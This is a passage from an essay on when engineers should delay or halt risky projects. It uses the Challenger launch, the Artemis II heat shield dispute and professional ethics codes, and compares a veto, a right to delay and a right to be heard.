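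Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer more to the rest of the group. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of their argument, they concede that the historical record does not support the principle. Following the principle would be especially risky for engineers, because someone who takes colleagues' silence as a sign that a project is safe may not realize that they are keeping quiet for the same reason. It would be safer for engineers to compare their evidence before anyone acts, and then vote in secret.

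### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide whether to wait. A delay pays when:

reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of waiting

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and each week of delay costs $20 million. In the first week, engineers run their most useful test and fix what they find, which cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, a benefit worth $100 million. The second week cuts the chance by half a point, worth $50 million, and the third by a quarter of a point, worth $25 million. A fourth week would be worth only $12.5 million, less than it costs, so they should end the delay after three weeks.

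This rule favors short delays because people usually do the most useful checks first, while the cost of waiting keeps growing. A delay that can be ended at any time makes sense even when most warnings are wrong. Suppose only one warning in 20 is right, and three weeks are enough to find out which. Checking a warning is then worth $500 million on average and costs $60 million. The same warning would not justify canceling a $2 billion project without checking.

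Statisticians later estimated that Challenger's risk was 13 percent at the launch temperature of 31 degrees and would have been about 2 percent at 60. By those estimates, waiting for 60 degrees would have been justified if the delay cost less than about a ninth of the value placed on the shuttle and its crew.

The rule works only if somebody uses the delay to test or repair something. Otherwise, the disaster is just as likely afterward. A manager who counts only the company's money can also misapply the rule, because the company pays for the delay while other people may suffer most of the loss. Before the event, people who disagree about a project usually disagree about how much a delay would reduce the danger.

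### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a disagreement of this kind before it sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Their Orion capsule had a heat shield made of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away gradually during reentry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in 2022, chunks of it broke off. NASA's inspector general counted more than 100 damaged places and warned that this and other faults posed "significant risks" to a crew (NASA OIG, 2024). NASA's engineers concluded that the Avcoat was not porous enough to let gas escape, so gas built up inside and cracked it.

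The Artemis II capsule already had its heat shield. Wattles (2026), in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*, reports that gas could escape through about 6 percent of the Artemis I shield's surface, and that this part did not crack. The Artemis II shield had no such areas. NASA kept it anyway and planned a steeper return so that the capsule would spend less time at the highest temperatures.

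Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher who had left NASA in 2019, wanted the agency to stand down until it could model how the cracks grew. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026), he describes a meeting at NASA headquarters on January 8. He had one day beforehand to read the technical documents. Jared Isaacman, NASA's new head, began by saying that the decision to fly was final, and Camarda was not allowed to present his case. Isaacman said he had called the meeting to gauge dissenting opinions.

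Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had helped review NASA's investigation and had his own doubts until that meeting. He agreed with Camarda that NASA had no full physical model of the cracking, but Chang reports in *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* that NASA's simulations persuaded him. They assumed that whenever a block of Avcoat got hot enough to crack, a whole layer of it would come off, and enough of the shield still survived.

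Camarda told Chang that his hunch was a 95 percent chance of a safe return, which meant a 1 in 20 chance of disaster. NASA's managers would not give a figure. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the managers left time for dissent at their final review in March and heard none. It is hard to know whether that silence meant agreement. Camarda says employees were afraid to speak, and that Dan Rasky, a heat shield expert, criticized the plan on television only after retiring. Olivas says he made himself available to anyone with concerns and heard from nobody.

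The crew landed safely on April 10. NASA (2026) reported that the shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces than on Artemis I, as its ground tests had suggested. By October, NASA had counted nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

The safe landing alone proves very little. If Camarda's figure of 1 in 20 was correct, the astronauts still had a 95 percent chance of coming home safely. Someone who thought before the launch that the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000 should still give the higher figure a probability of about 49 percent after the landing. If the risk was 1 in 20 per flight, it would take 59 flights for the chance of an unbroken record of safe landings to fall below 5 percent.

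The number of damaged spots is much better evidence. Camarda had predicted that changing the return path would do little to keep the shield from breaking up. He read NASA's data as showing that over 40 percent of the larger chunks had come off Artemis I before the stage of the descent that NASA blamed. But the damage fell by about 90 percent, so NASA was right about the return path and Camarda was wrong.

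But the result does not show that putting people on board was wise. Scientific American reports that Camarda also objected to using the new path without first testing it on an uncrewed mission. Such a test would presumably have shown the same improvement without risking anyone, though it would have taken time and money.

Before the flight, Camarda had told Wattles that he expected the crew to return safely and feared NASA would take this as proof that it made decisions well. Olivas shared the worry. "When we get lucky, sometimes we trade that for being good," he said.

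Paul Hill, one of the reviewers, argues that the critics did not have all the information and that his own team needed weeks to understand the problem, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* That is probably true, but NASA had restricted the documents. It could have made Camarda a better-informed critic by giving him more than a day with them.

### The case for

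The people a project endangers often do not know about the danger and have not agreed to it. The Artemis II astronauts followed the heat shield investigation and listened to the final review, but nobody told Challenger's crew about the argument over the O-rings. Airline passengers are similarly uninformed on every flight, so an engineer may be the only person who can both see a fault and speak up for them.

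In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members that their first professional obligation was to protect the interests of their client or employer. Later codes put the public first. The National Society of Professional Engineers now requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If overruling their judgment endangers life or property, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code, members should also report risks, but the code includes a warning that careless reporting can itself do harm.

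These codes impose a duty but provide little power to stop a project. A professional society can expel a member, but it cannot force a company to delay its work, and many engineers and programmers do not belong to one.

The philosopher Richard De George tried to define when an engineer should tell the public about a dangerous product. He developed his conditions in the early 1980s while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when hit from behind. In his view, disclosure is permissible if the product threatens serious harm to the public and the employee has told a superior and then tried every channel inside the company, up to the board if necessary. It becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will lead to the necessary change.

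Before the second crash, Ed Pierson, the Boeing factory manager, already met De George's conditions for being permitted to go public, because he had taken his warnings as far as the board. It is less clear that he had a duty to do so, since his evidence concerned the factory and could not have revealed the fault in MCAS. De George's conditions are poorly suited to an emergency. Thiokol's engineers had one evening, too little time to try every channel, and their data would not have convinced everyone.

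Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this approach treats the employee as a bystander who happens to be able to prevent harm. Whistleblowers rarely prevent harm, so disclosure would seldom be a duty under De George's last condition. Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission, for example, came too late to save the crew. Davis based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that employees must speak out when they justifiably believe that their own work will contribute to a serious wrong if they stay silent. On this view, Boisjoly's silence would have helped Thiokol mislead the public about the accident.

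The wish to avoid complicity explains many of the protests at Google better than the wish to prevent harm does, because employees who expected another company to do the military work still did not want to do it themselves. But complicity fits Frances Haugen's disclosures about Instagram less well, because she had not worked on that product. De George's approach can cover someone who learns of a danger by chance, a case that Davis's largely doesn't address.

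Both philosophers were writing about when to disclose. Neither argument shows that an employee should be able to make everyone else stop working.

### A veto, a delay or a hearing

A veto gives the most protection when the insider is right, but also does the most damage when they are wrong. It works best for a narrow question with an agreed standard, such as whether a part meets its specification. Boeing's representatives had roughly this power, but it didn't stop MCAS because MCAS did not appear to break a rule. A broader veto could have covered the problem, but it would also have let representatives block work over mistaken fears.

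A right to delay suits new dangers better. It might let two qualified people halt a step for a fixed number of days, after which work would resume unless the person in charge extended the pause. A second delay would require new evidence, so that opponents couldn't use a series of short delays as a veto. Such a right would have given Thiokol's engineers the delay they wanted. But a short pause can set a project back by much longer. Artemis II could launch only on the first six days of April or on the 30th, so a one-week delay from April 1 would have pushed the launch to April 30.

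The easiest of the three to grant is a right to be heard by whoever makes the final decision. It also answers the democratic objection, since the elected or accountable person still decides. But a hearing can be useless if it comes too late, as it did for Camarda, who was in the room with NASA's head after the decision had been made. Before the Challenger launch, William Lucas of NASA's Marshall center learned of Thiokol's doubts only secondhand. Insiders need to speak for themselves, before the decision and with access to the evidence. The decision-maker should also have to give written reasons, so that others can later judge the decision by what people knew at the time.

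A right to delay and a right to be heard work well together, because the delay makes time for the hearing. A false alarm would then usually delay the project by days, so a less careful competitor would gain little. These rights would not have satisfied the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, since they got a hearing and still lost.
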